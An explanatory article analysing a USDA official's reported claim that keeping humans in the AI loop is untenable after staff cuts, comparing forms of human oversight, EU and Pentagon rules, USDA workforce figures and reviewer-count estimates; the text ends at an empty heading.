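# The USDA official's claim that keeping a human in the AI loop is untenable

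## What the USDA official said

Keeping a "human in the loop" means a person must approve each output or action of an AI system before it takes effect. US federal agencies commonly rely on this safeguard, and officials repeat the phrase so often that it has become an adage. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that the practice was "untenable". He said that the government no longer had the resources for it and that AI tools would have to do the work and report to staff afterwards.

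Will (2026) reported the remark the next day in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, an article for the federal technology news site FedScoop. The official made the remark at the Innovation Summit held by FedInsider, a trade publisher. GovEvents' *Innovation Summit 2026* lists officials alongside speakers from companies that sell to the government, including OpenAI, Dell, Intel and the defense firm Anduril. The listing also cites the federal inventory of AI uses, which grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of the 2025 entries.

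Will quoted Rojas as saying that a human in the loop was untenable "in our industry or in government" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will's paraphrase covers only USDA, saying that cutbacks had left the department without the resources and contract support (work by outside firms) to keep a person in the loop. This narrower claim is easier to test because USDA has a headcount, while "our industry", presumably information technology, has no useful equivalent.

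### USDA and AI agents

USDA's *Our Mission* gives the department's goals as economic opportunity for farmers, a safe and affordable food supply, the care of public lands, rural development and the reduction of hunger. Besides advising farmers, its staff make farm loans, inspect meat and poultry, manage the national forests and fund food benefits for poor households. An AI error there could misroute a help-desk ticket or keep a family from getting a payment it needed. Rojas did not specify which tasks he had in mind.

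He was describing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using software tools. Typically, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or an email account. The model picks a tool and writes a command for it. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step, until the task is done. An agent's mistake can change a record or send a letter, while a chatbot only answers questions, so its mistakes take effect only if somebody acts on them.

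One example is the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, a Department of Transportation agency that handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that the agency sees a role for AI agents in low-risk steps such as asking a trucking company for documents. With a human in the loop, an employee would read and approve each request before it went out. Under the arrangement Rojas proposed, the employee would learn of the request afterward. This could save employees a lot of work, because an agent that takes twenty steps to finish a job would otherwise need twenty approvals.

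Rojas was not the first federal official to argue along these lines. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several Transportation Department units, said in May 2026 that for some uses the human had to get out of the loop. While Rojas's concern was that staff had left, Saini argued that a person would always be the "limiting factor" on speed, which would be true even at a fully staffed agency.

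### His conditions, and his call for regulation

Will reported that Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", meaning that an agent could reach only the data and functions its task requires. Security specialists call this least privilege. Rojas would let an agent run without a person only if the agency had a really good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and had "a great demilitarized zone within your agency, like we do at USDA". A risk management framework is a procedure for identifying a system's risks, choosing protections and deciding whether the system may operate. A demilitarized zone is a separate part of a network that stands between outside connections and internal systems.

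He also proposed continuous monitoring of the networks and the tools, which means automatically collecting and checking records of what systems and users do on an ongoing basis. He tied this to zero trust, a security approach that checks every access request wherever on the network it comes from. He said the whole arrangement "strikes a balance". By his own account, though, part of this replacement for human approval was unfinished. He said it would take unconventional thinking that people in his position were "still trying to develop", and that vendors would have to "really up their game" in how they build AI into the products agencies buy.

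The list reflects a security lead's priorities. Most of the items limit what an agent can reach or help staff notice problems on the network. None directly concerns whether the agent's answer is correct. An agent with very narrow permissions on a well-separated network can still misread a loan application it is allowed to open.

In November 2026, soon after he expressed confidence in USDA's own defenses, hackers broke into the department's system for paying farmers, according to an NBC News report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Department of Agriculture hit by cyberattack this week* (2026). Xinhua's account does not connect the breach with AI agents or the demilitarized zone.

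Rojas also asked for more regulation, saying the country should start "coalescing around development of some rules and regulations". He "kind of" disagreed with the administration, which he said wanted to give AI companies "free rein". He cited railroads and nuclear energy as past examples of good regulation. He said the purpose was to use the tools safely and to protect against "bad actors", by which he meant China, Russia and other hostile states.

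Wanting stricter rules for AI companies is consistent with wanting less human approval inside agencies. Rojas may have wanted to move some of the burden of safety from agency staff, whom he thought he no longer had, to the firms that make the tools. That would fit his demand that vendors do better. But he did not say what the rules should contain, and his examples do not make it clear.

### The other speakers

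Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favored keeping humans in the loop. He said that AI already poses a real threat to security, that protections agencies had thought extremely secure "become meaningless", and that the barbarians "are at the gate right now". He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences."

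Phogat and Rojas were both worried about security but came to opposite conclusions, and neither rebutted the other's main point. Phogat's point about responsibility does not depend on how many employees an agency has. If an agency is responsible for what its agents do, it remains responsible after the reviewers have left. But in the remarks Will quoted, Phogat did not explain where the reviewers would come from.

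The remaining officials talked mostly about how to govern a growing amount of AI. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was building infrastructure to apply policies, data governance and financial controls to AI, because doing so later would be "like herding cats". He also said that a research body has a fairly high tolerance for risk, and that AI had let it reach the point of failure in days instead of months. Failing faster is an advantage in research, but it is poorly suited to a benefits office, where failures can hurt the people it serves.

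Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, called governance essential and said it had to be "active". Her account has some bearing on Rojas's staffing problem, because AI projects take up staff time well before anyone reviews an output. The Library's program of AI experiments often attracts more proposals than staff can support, since each one needs a lot of their help. The Library has also created an "AI ops" role for the operational work.

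Gray Barrett of the State Department described training that teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools to use and how not to use them. He estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. If that is roughly right, some of the saved time could in principle go to checking AI output, although Barrett did not suggest this. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile, said his agency uses only specific models so that it can "trust exactly what these models are going to produce", and that it also uses continuous monitoring. Restricting the choice of model is another way to reduce the need for review, and it is at least meant to improve the output.

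### The standing of the remark

Rojas, who holds a management position, presented the claim as his opinion, beginning with "I think". The Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees AI at USDA, in coordination with departmental leadership, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI strategy. The department also states there that human judgment, accountability and oversight "remain essential components" of everything it does with AI, and that it does not use AI to replace its workforce.

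That statement contradicts Rojas less than it appears to, since "oversight" can include a person reading an agent's report the next morning. USDA's guidelines on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, are harder to reconcile with what Rojas said. According to a summary in slides hosted by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), users must manually review work products for errors and biases and maintain "human validation and intervention protocols". That is close to the practice Rojas called untenable. The slides predate a departmental regulation due in December 2025, which may have changed the wording.

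Will's article is the only known account of the remark. No recording or transcript of the session, USDA response, or follow-up reporting appears to have surfaced by early December 2026. Rojas said "untenable" in response to something, perhaps a moderator's question or another speaker's claim, and readers have only the reporter's description of what that was. It is therefore unclear whether he meant that no AI output can have a human reviewer or made the much weaker claim that not every output can. His references to networks and to "tools that we buy" suggest that he was thinking more about IT and security software than about decisions on farmers or food benefits, but that is a guess.

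He named no AI system either. The USDA project he is on record as describing, at another summit in April 2026, relied on human inspectors. During the previous year's avian flu outbreak, USDA used image-recognition software on aerial photographs to map poultry farms and estimate where outbreaks were likely. The software's results determined where inspectors went, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Agencies Navigate Tradeoffs Between AI Speed, Security*. A more recent USDA project is also cautious. In November 2026, the department began using an AI tool as an extra check on crop report data, keeping its existing statistical procedures in place, according to KXEL's *USDA turns to AI to help validate crop report data* (2026).

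### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction from Rojas's quoted words and Will's paraphrase. Rojas did not set out a formal argument, and the phrase "acceptable risk" in the last line is not his.

1. Reviewing every AI output takes people.
2. USDA no longer has those people.
3. So case-by-case review cannot continue.
4. Restricted and monitored agents can act first and report afterwards at acceptable risk.

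The first premise is close to a truism, though the number of people needed depends on how much output the AI produces and how long each check takes. The second has some support, since *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026) reports that the department lost 21 percent of its workforce in 2025. That figure does not show whether the losses fell on the people who would do the reviewing.

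The first gap in the argument is at the third line, which follows from the two before it only if USDA keeps producing at least as much AI output as it does now. An agency that cannot review everything could also run fewer agents, or keep human approval only for decisions that can hurt people. Rojas seems to have ruled out the first option because the shortage of reviewers also leaves too few people to do the work themselves, which is why he wanted the tools to "do the work." The second option is compatible with nearly everything he said.

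The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the staff shortage does not support. Premises 1 to 3 show at most that USDA lacks the staff for a particular safeguard. They don't show that the agents are safe without it, just as a hospital's shortage of anesthetists doesn't show that surgery can go ahead without one. If restricted and monitored agents are safe enough, a fully staffed department should use them too, and the cuts are irrelevant. If they are not, the shortage is a reason to give agents less work. Rojas offered no error rate, test result or threshold for a good enough "balance". His alternative would also still need staff to read what the agents report.

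## The forms of human oversight

Human oversight comes in degrees, although officials often talk as if an agency either has it or does not. Engineers have distinguished between these degrees since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Signals travel slowly through water, so an operator at the surface cannot steer every movement and has to leave some decisions to the vehicle's computer. The study set out ten levels for dividing the work between operator and computer.

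At level 1 the person makes every decision, and over the next three levels the computer contributes more and more of the options and advice. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it notifies the person in time to stop the action. At level 7 it does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did. At level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and by level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

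Will quoted Rojas as wanting AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", which is nearly a paraphrase of level 7. But level 7 requires only that the computer send a report. It doesn't specify whether anybody reads it, how soon, or what they can do about a mistake. The definitions below therefore start from what the person does.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What the person sees | Effect on harm |
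|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The person, by approving; only then does the AI act | Each proposed action, before it takes effect | Can prevent it |
| Human on the loop | The AI | The AI's actions as they happen, with a way to stop them | Can prevent it if the person is quick enough; otherwise can limit it |
| After-the-fact review | The AI | A record of all completed actions, or of a sample | Can correct it and prevent repeats |
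| Human appeal on request | The AI | Only the cases that somebody contests | Can correct it for those who appeal |
| No human role | The AI | Nothing, or a log that nobody has to read | Neither prevents nor corrects it |

A person is on the loop only if they have time to intervene before the agent finishes. If a supervisor needs thirty seconds to notice a problem and press stop, and the agent finishes in two, the supervisor can only review the action afterward. An agency can allow time to intervene by making the agent announce each action and wait, say, ten minutes for an objection. The supervisor then has a chance to prevent harm, but silence counts as consent, so actions go ahead even when the supervisor is away.

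Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions after the fact is a good way to find common errors but a poor way to correct individual ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer checks a random 5 percent and recognizes every error in that sample. The reviewer will find about five errors and miss about 95. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent, so the agency will almost certainly learn that the agent has a problem. If the agent gets only three actions wrong, the chance drops to about 14 percent, which is a serious weakness if the rare errors are also the severe ones.

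Sheridan and Verplank's scale leaves out appeals, since it covers only an operator and a computer. In a government program, the person harmed is usually neither. An appeal works only if that person knows about the decision, suspects a mistake and has time to contest it. People don't appeal errors in their own favor, so appeals are also a biased measure of how often the agency's AI is wrong.

An agency can remove people from one step of a process and keep them in others. In the trucking example, an employee could still examine the documents that companies sent back to the agent. FedScoop reports that the motor carrier agency thinks many fraudulent carriers are escaping its checks. If agents sent more requests than employees can, employees might review more of those carriers.

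### What "report back" would commit USDA to

Rojas's phrase fits several of these arrangements. If someone watches the agents while they work and the report only marks the end of the job, he was describing a human on the loop. USDA would then need a person on duty whenever agents were running, with a working control to stop them. The continuous monitoring he mentioned could help, but someone would still have to respond to alerts at any hour.

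If staff read every report afterward, USDA would have full after-the-fact review. This would save time because agents would not have to wait for approval at each step. It might save little labor, since checking a loan file properly takes about as long after the decision as before it. To save labor, staff would have to read less, such as one summary instead of twenty approval requests, and an agent's summary of its own work can leave out its mistakes.

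Reviewing a sample suits a short-staffed department better. USDA would have to choose a sampling rate and accept that most errors outside the sample would stand unless somebody complained. Many of those affected would be farmers or food companies, who would not receive a report made "to us". They would need notice of the decision and a way to request human review, neither of which Rojas mentions in the quoted remarks.

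On the loosest reading, the agent files a report that nobody has to open, which leaves a record but amounts to no human role. That would be hard to reconcile with USDA's statement that its AI systems are "subject to appropriate review and oversight". The other readings could all satisfy it, because "appropriate" sets no minimum.

Rojas's claim could also be read as allowing an arrangement that changes little, in which an agent gathers the records and drafts a recommendation, and an employee makes the decision. The employee would still be in the loop for the only step that affects people outside the department. Since Rojas called keeping a human in the loop untenable, he presumably wanted agents to have more autonomy than this for at least some tasks.

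### Four test tasks

How much of this is acceptable depends on whether staff can undo the action, how fast it has to happen and who would be harmed by an error. The four tasks here are hypothetical but resemble USDA's work.

Resetting a password is mostly harmless. A locked-out employee wants a new one within minutes, and if the agent resets the wrong account, the help desk can reset it again with only some working time lost. Reviewing a sample of resets afterward usually seems adequate. But if an impostor requested the reset, the help desk can't undo all the damage by canceling the new password, because the intruder may already have copied files, which harms the people named in them. Accounts that open sensitive systems therefore justify human approval before a reset, and there are presumably few enough of them to make this practical.

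The case for letting an agent act first is strongest for blocking suspicious network connections. An intruder can do damage before an analyst picks up the alert, and the analyst can restore the connection later if it was harmless. A wrong block could still cut a county office off from its loan system in the middle of an appointment, but a person on the loop can keep the interruption short. USDA could also cap the number of connections an agent may cut without approval, so that one bad judgment doesn't take a whole region offline.

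Recommending denial of a farm loan is different in almost every respect. A day's delay for a careful reading does little damage. The department can reverse a denial, but a farmer who gets the money after planting time may have lost the season, and the farmer bears nearly all of that loss. Appeal alone is therefore a weak safeguard, and no denial should take effect until a loan officer approves it. USDA could save labor by reviewing recommended approvals more lightly, but when an approval is wrong, taxpayers may lose the money and the borrower may take on a debt the farm cannot repay.

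When software flags meat for inspection, the danger is the contaminated meat it fails to flag. A flag only prompts an inspector to take a closer look, and a false one delays the plant slightly. But an inspector who checks only the flagged meat never sees the misses, despite being formally in the loop. The software has to keep up with a moving production line, and nobody can reverse the error once people have eaten contaminated meat. If inspectors still examine every carcass, the flags are an extra check and a miss may do no additional harm. If the flags determine which carcasses get examined, inspectors also need to check a random sample of the rest before the plant ships it.

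Rojas's arrangement would suit the network block and most password resets. It would be a bad way to deny loans, and in meat inspection its safety would depend on what happened to the unflagged carcasses. A single rule for all AI tasks, whether "always approve first" or "always report back", would be wrong for some of these tasks.

### When a reviewer is more than nominal

A person can hold any of these positions without affecting the outcome. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, describes human oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is reviewing it.

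To have a real chance of changing a result, a reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The reviewer needs to see the material behind the AI's output as well as the output itself. A loan officer who sees only a score of 41 out of 100, for example, has to accept the score or guess whether it is right.

A reviewer with 400 files to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if they take no breaks. A competent reviewer also knows both the subject and the system's usual mistakes, so an IT contractor who understands the software well may still be unable to judge a crop budget.

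A reviewer can easily have authority on paper but little in practice. A loan officer who has to write a memo for every disagreement with the AI, but not for agreeing, has a reason to agree. In after-the-fact review, the reviewer also needs the power to undo the action and suspend the agent. A reviewer who meets all four conditions may still miss an error, but one who fails any of the four is unlikely to make much difference.

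### Two official formulations

The European Union and the US Defense Department have both written human oversight into their rules, but in very different ways. Neither set of rules applies to USDA's civilian work, which falls under the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

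The list covers information, competence and authority reasonably well but does not mention time. A court might read the requirement that oversight be "commensurate with the risks" as including enough time, but an agency could give its loan officers every tool on the list and still allow them 72 seconds a file. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest standard, since someone can know about the bias and still go along with the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in the law.

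Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A person on the loop could satisfy it, but someone reading a report the following week probably would not, because the overseer must be able to interrupt the system. It requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A department in the position Rojas described would struggle to find even one reviewer per case.

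None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. The wording of Article 14 appears unchanged, but the regulation softened a related duty on staff competence. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding.

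The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This need not mean approving each shot, since a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" with having a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" with having a human on the loop. The Pentagon's remaining category is "autonomous".

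The directive's other requirements are more specific than that phrase. Operators must have a readily understandable interface, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get more input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before fielding.

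Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review, provided they target equipment and not people. The case for the network block is similar, since speed matters and the target is a thing, but the directive excludes cyber capabilities. USDA could also adopt senior approval for whole types of agent. Examining a type closely once would take far fewer people than approving every action, but it would not catch an error in a particular farmer's file.

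The Pentagon may change the directive's wording. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to ...", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and there seems to be no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

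The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft does not detail what that judgment would look like. Enacting the draft in that form would make the phrase harder to abandon without clarifying what it means.

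## Whether USDA has enough staff to review AI output

Rojas's second premise is that USDA no longer has enough staff to review what its AI systems produce. USDA's workforce fell by 20 percent, from about 91,000 employees in December 2024 to about 73,000 in March 2026, according to *Department of Agriculture*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Losses ranged from 12 percent at the Forest Service to 41 percent at the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which funds research.

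The USDA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of Agriculture Staffing Levels* (2025) reports that 15,114 of the 20,306 employees who left between January and mid-June 2025 took an offer called deferred resignation. Employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September 2025 could go on paid leave until then.

The paid leave makes headcounts hard to compare. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts 93,418 USDA employees in June 2025, slightly more than in December 2024, because it includes everyone in pay status. That presumably covers people on paid leave, as well as seasonal workers. The inspector general counted people as gone once they had agreed to go, which is the better method here because people on paid leave can't review AI output. By January 2026, GAO's count had dropped to 74,956. Over the year, USDA had lost 26,160 people and hired 6,203.

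The inspector general also broke the losses down by agency. The table shows losses in the parts of USDA whose work is closest to the four test tasks, and in the division that hears appeals against the department's decisions.

| Part of USDA | Related task | Staff at end of 2024 | Departures by mid-June 2025 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Chief Information Officer | Password resets, network blocks | 1,580 | 357 | 23% |
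| Farm Service Agency, without county offices | Farm loans | 3,402 | 806 | 24% |
| Farm Service Agency county offices | Farm loans and other farm programs | 15,837 | 1,082 | 7% |
| Food Safety and Inspection Service | Meat inspection | 8,356 | 775 | 9% |
| National Appeals Division | Appeals | 68 | 13 | 19% |

These figures leave out new hires, so the net losses may be smaller. Meat inspection lost a much smaller share of its people than IT did, so a department-wide percentage is a poor guide to any one task. If USDA let AI agents act first and relied on appeals to correct their mistakes, the appeals would go to a division that had just lost 13 of its 68 staff.

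### IT staff and contracts

Rojas works in IT, so the losses there are the best test of his claim. The inspector general put them at 23 percent, but USDA's budget notes from two consecutive years show a drop of only 2 percent. The Office of the Chief Information Officer had 1,581 permanent full-time employees on 30 September 2024 and 1,547 on the same date in 2025. The second date was the deadline for deferred resignations, so the later count probably includes people who had stopped working months earlier.

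The department's plans for 2026 are more consistent with the larger loss. Most of the office's staff work for the Working Capital Fund, which charges USDA's agencies for services such as networks, cybersecurity and the help desk. According to USDA's notes on the fund, IT posts serving the department fall 18 percent, from 1,411 in 2024 to an estimated 1,152 in 2026. These figures exclude the software developers that some parts of USDA have on their own staff.

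Will's paraphrase of Rojas also mentioned a lack of contract support, and the budget notes support this. In 2025 USDA and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, reviewed more than 1,480 of the department's IT contracts. They projected $394 million in savings or "cost avoidance" over 2025 and 2026, in an IT portfolio of about $3 billion. Cost avoidance is expected spending that the department will no longer incur, so not all of the $394 million is a cut. The Working Capital Fund spent $551 million on services from outside the government in 2025, and USDA estimates that it will spend $319 million in 2026. That is 42 percent less than in 2025, which was a high year, and 24 percent less than in 2024. The fund also pays for finance and mail services, so IT accounts for only part of this spending.

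These numbers make the second premise plausible for IT but don't settle it, because USDA does not appear to have published how many employees or contractors review AI output, or how many did before the cuts. The 357 people who left the IT office may have maintained servers or managed budgets. The office's headcount hardly matters for decisions outside IT, because the person qualified to review a farm loan, for example, is a loan officer.

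The word "resources" also covers money, and USDA is still spending heavily on technology. In April 2026 it signed a $300 million purchasing agreement with the data analysis company Palantir, according to *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization* (Will, 2026). The agreement includes "One Farmer, One File", a project to give each farmer a single record. USDA has asked Congress for another $55 million in 2027 for farm IT systems, including that project and a replacement for its old farm loan software.

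Seventeen reviewers would cost about $2.6 million a year, less than 5 percent of the $55 million request. This estimate uses the average salary of about $110,000 that USDA expects for the fund's staff on the government's general pay scale in 2026, plus roughly 39 percent for benefits. The shortage may be real for Rojas, who does not set the department's budget, but it is partly a result of what the department chooses to fund.

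Money alone would not get USDA the reviewers. GAO noted in June 2026 that the administration had extended the federal hiring freeze indefinitely, with exemptions for some posts. According to USDA's notes, the department has a faster way to hire temporary IT specialists, but it is unclear whether the freeze allows USDA to hire reviewers that way.

### The reorganization and the missing analysis

In July 2025 the department announced that it would move thousands of posts from the Washington area to five hubs around the country. Government Executive's *USDA is moving forward with various reorgs despite legal questions* (2026) puts the number at 2,600 employees. The department's 2026 funding bill barred it from reorganizing or relocating staff without authorization, but the chief of the Forest Service told lawmakers that government lawyers had advised him he could go ahead.

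Agencies usually lose staff when they relocate jobs, because some people refuse to move. Politico's *Democrats criticize USDA's Vaden over reorganization plan* reports that USDA expected two-thirds of its employees to relocate, and quotes Representative Angie Craig calling that estimate "bullshit". If the estimate were right and applied to all 2,600, the department would lose the other third, nearly 870 people. *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, August 2026) reported that internal data showed the department preparing for significant turnover.

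Federal employee unions sued over the reorganization plans. The American Federation of Government Employees called the plans an unlawful attempt at a reduction in force, the formal procedure for eliminating federal jobs, according to Federal News Network's *The debate over USDA mass reorganization plans intensifies* (2026). Douglas (2026) reported in *US farm agency reorganization lacks transparency, federal watchdog says* that a federal judge ruled for the unions in October and blocked the reorganization. The relocations were still on hold in early November. The order may slow further staff losses, but it does not bring back employees who have already left.

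GAO asked USDA for the analysis behind the plan and got no answer. GAO could not tell whether the department had considered the effects on services, or whether it had done any strategic workforce planning, which means comparing the work ahead with the people and skills needed to do it. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins replied in a letter of 30 September 2026. According to Douglas, she wrote that she had deliberated for months over the reorganization, and she called the GAO report "partisan shenanigans". Two Democrats, Craig and Senator Amy Klobuchar, had requested the report, which may explain her suspicion but has no bearing on whether the analysis exists.

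One would expect a workforce plan to cover which AI systems need human review, who is qualified to do it and how many of those people remain. Without one, neither Rojas, citing a smaller department, nor a critic, citing its 73,000 remaining employees, can show whether USDA has enough reviewers.

But Rollins also testified to Congress in April 2026 that the administration had inherited a "significantly overstaffed" department, Government Executive reported. If she was right, the cuts removed people USDA did not need, and it should still have enough staff for essential checks. She conceded that some Farm Service Agency county offices were short of staff. She also said that new technology would make the smaller workforce easier to absorb, and Rojas agrees with her on that.

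### AI as a replacement for lost staff

In August 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the staffing cuts. By then, more than 148,000 civil servants had left the government. Barbaccia called AI "the number one thing" that would help people cope with the shortages. The interview appears in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025).

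However, Barbaccia left the decision to a person, saying AI should gather the data "that a human needs to make a decision" and present it quickly and clearly. Rojas went further fourteen months later, proposing agents that would do the work and report back. Both proposals would save the hours employees spend collecting information, but Rojas's would also save the hours they spend deciding, when they might notice a mistake.

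Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had served in the Biden administration, told the same publication that firing experienced workers and then trying to replace their knowledge with AI "doesn't work". According to the article, many agencies had also lost the staff they would need to introduce the AI. Both objections also apply to reviewing AI output. The employee best able to recognize a bad answer about an old loan system has probably used that system for years, and deferred resignation gave such employees a paid way to leave.

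AI use has grown quickly since then. Barbaccia expected the number of federal uses to double from its 2025 level, according to FedScoop's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia on AI-ready federal talent*. The number of uses is a poor measure of the amount of output, because one use may produce ten documents a year and another a million. Still, with more uses and fewer employees, there are fewer potential reviewers for each system.

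There is less evidence that AI has filled the gap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found AI use concentrated in a handful of large agencies and listed workforce capacity as one of the constraints. The cost-cutting drive may even have slowed adoption. The Department of Government Efficiency, which led many of the cuts, presented AI as a way to shrink the workforce, and Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that this made an already difficult environment worse. Barbaccia was due to leave the government on 31 August 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026).

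The shortages have persisted in at least some parts of USDA. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, which helps farmers conserve soil and water, had 8,882 employees in June 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce*. It planned to hire 272 more, which would leave it 346 short of its own goal. The agency would presumably not still be trying to hire if AI had replaced the missing staff. The plan also shows that USDA can add people where it decides it needs them.

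### How many reviewers a help desk would need

USDA has already tried AI at its IT help desk, so the help desk is a good place to test the first premise, that reviewing every AI output takes people. Cal Poly DxHub's *Leveraging RAG and AI to Redefine IT Support at the USDA* describes a prototype chatbot that a university team built with the department. When an employee describes a problem, the chatbot searches USDA's support articles and uses a language model to turn the relevant passages into step-by-step instructions. It can pass complex problems to a person. Separately, USDA's internal AI Lab evaluated the development of a help-desk agent in 2025. Neither source gives an error rate.

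The help desk receives about 250,000 tickets (requests for support) a year, or roughly 1,000 per working day, and people handle nearly all of them. The following calculation uses 2,000 a day to make the test harder. The number of reviewers needed is:

reviewers = items × share reviewed × minutes per item ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

If checking an AI answer takes 3 minutes and a reviewer has six productive hours a day, or 360 minutes, then reviewing all 2,000 tickets a day would take 16.7 people (2,000 × 3 ÷ 360). That is under 1.5 percent of the 1,152 IT posts that USDA estimates for 2026. At the actual volume of about 1,000 tickets a day, it would take 8.3 people.

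Review takes far fewer people if reviewers concentrate on the tickets that could do the most harm. If 40 of the 2,000 tickets involve sensitive accounts or unusual permissions, reviewers could check all 40 plus a random 5 percent of the other 1,960, which is 98 tickets. Reading these 138 tickets would take 1.15 people.

Reviewing only a sample of ordinary tickets leaves most of their errors uncorrected. If 1 percent of the 1,960 ordinary tickets are wrong, there are 19 or 20 errors a day, and reviewers will find about one of them and miss the other 18 or 19. The chance that a day's sample of 98 tickets contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^98, or 63 percent. Over five days, it is 1 − 0.99^490, or more than 99 percent.

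| Daily review plan | Tickets read | Reviewers needed | Chance of finding an ordinary error that day | Ordinary errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket | 2,000 | 16.7 | Nearly 100% | 0 |
| 40 riskiest and 300 others | 340 | 2.8 | 95% | 16 or 17 |
| 40 riskiest and 98 others | 138 | 1.15 | 63% | 18 or 19 |
| 40 riskiest only | 40 | 0.33 | 0% | 19 or 20 |

Tripling the sample gives the department earlier warning but barely reduces the number of errors that go uncorrected. A sample mainly helps if somebody acts on what it finds, for example by correcting the support article behind a wrong answer or switching the AI off. The formula leaves out the staff time this takes.

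Several of the assumptions make review look more effective than it would be. Reviewers in the table recognize every error they see, which real reviewers do not. Someone also has to pick out the 40 riskiest tickets, and an impostor's request may look like an ordinary password problem. But the help desk has a check that takes no reviewer time, because employees will complain if their printer still doesn't work after they follow the AI's advice. Most government work lacks this check. For example, a farmer may never know that a payment was calculated wrongly.

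If an employee takes 15 minutes to resolve a ticket by hand, 2,000 tickets a day need 83 people. Reviewing the AI's answers needs 17, so even a help desk that checked every answer would free 66 people. If it lost a fifth of its original 83 staff, the remaining 67 or so could check 8,000 AI answers a day. On these assumptions, the cuts would leave too few people for full review only if output also rose more than fourfold.

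But the advantage disappears if a person must approve every step an agent takes. If an agent resolves a ticket in 20 steps and a person spends one minute on each, the ticket takes 20 minutes of staff time. The help desk would then need 111 people, more than it needed without AI. In that case, it is fair to call keeping a human in the loop "untenable", even at a fully staffed department.

### What a shortage rules out

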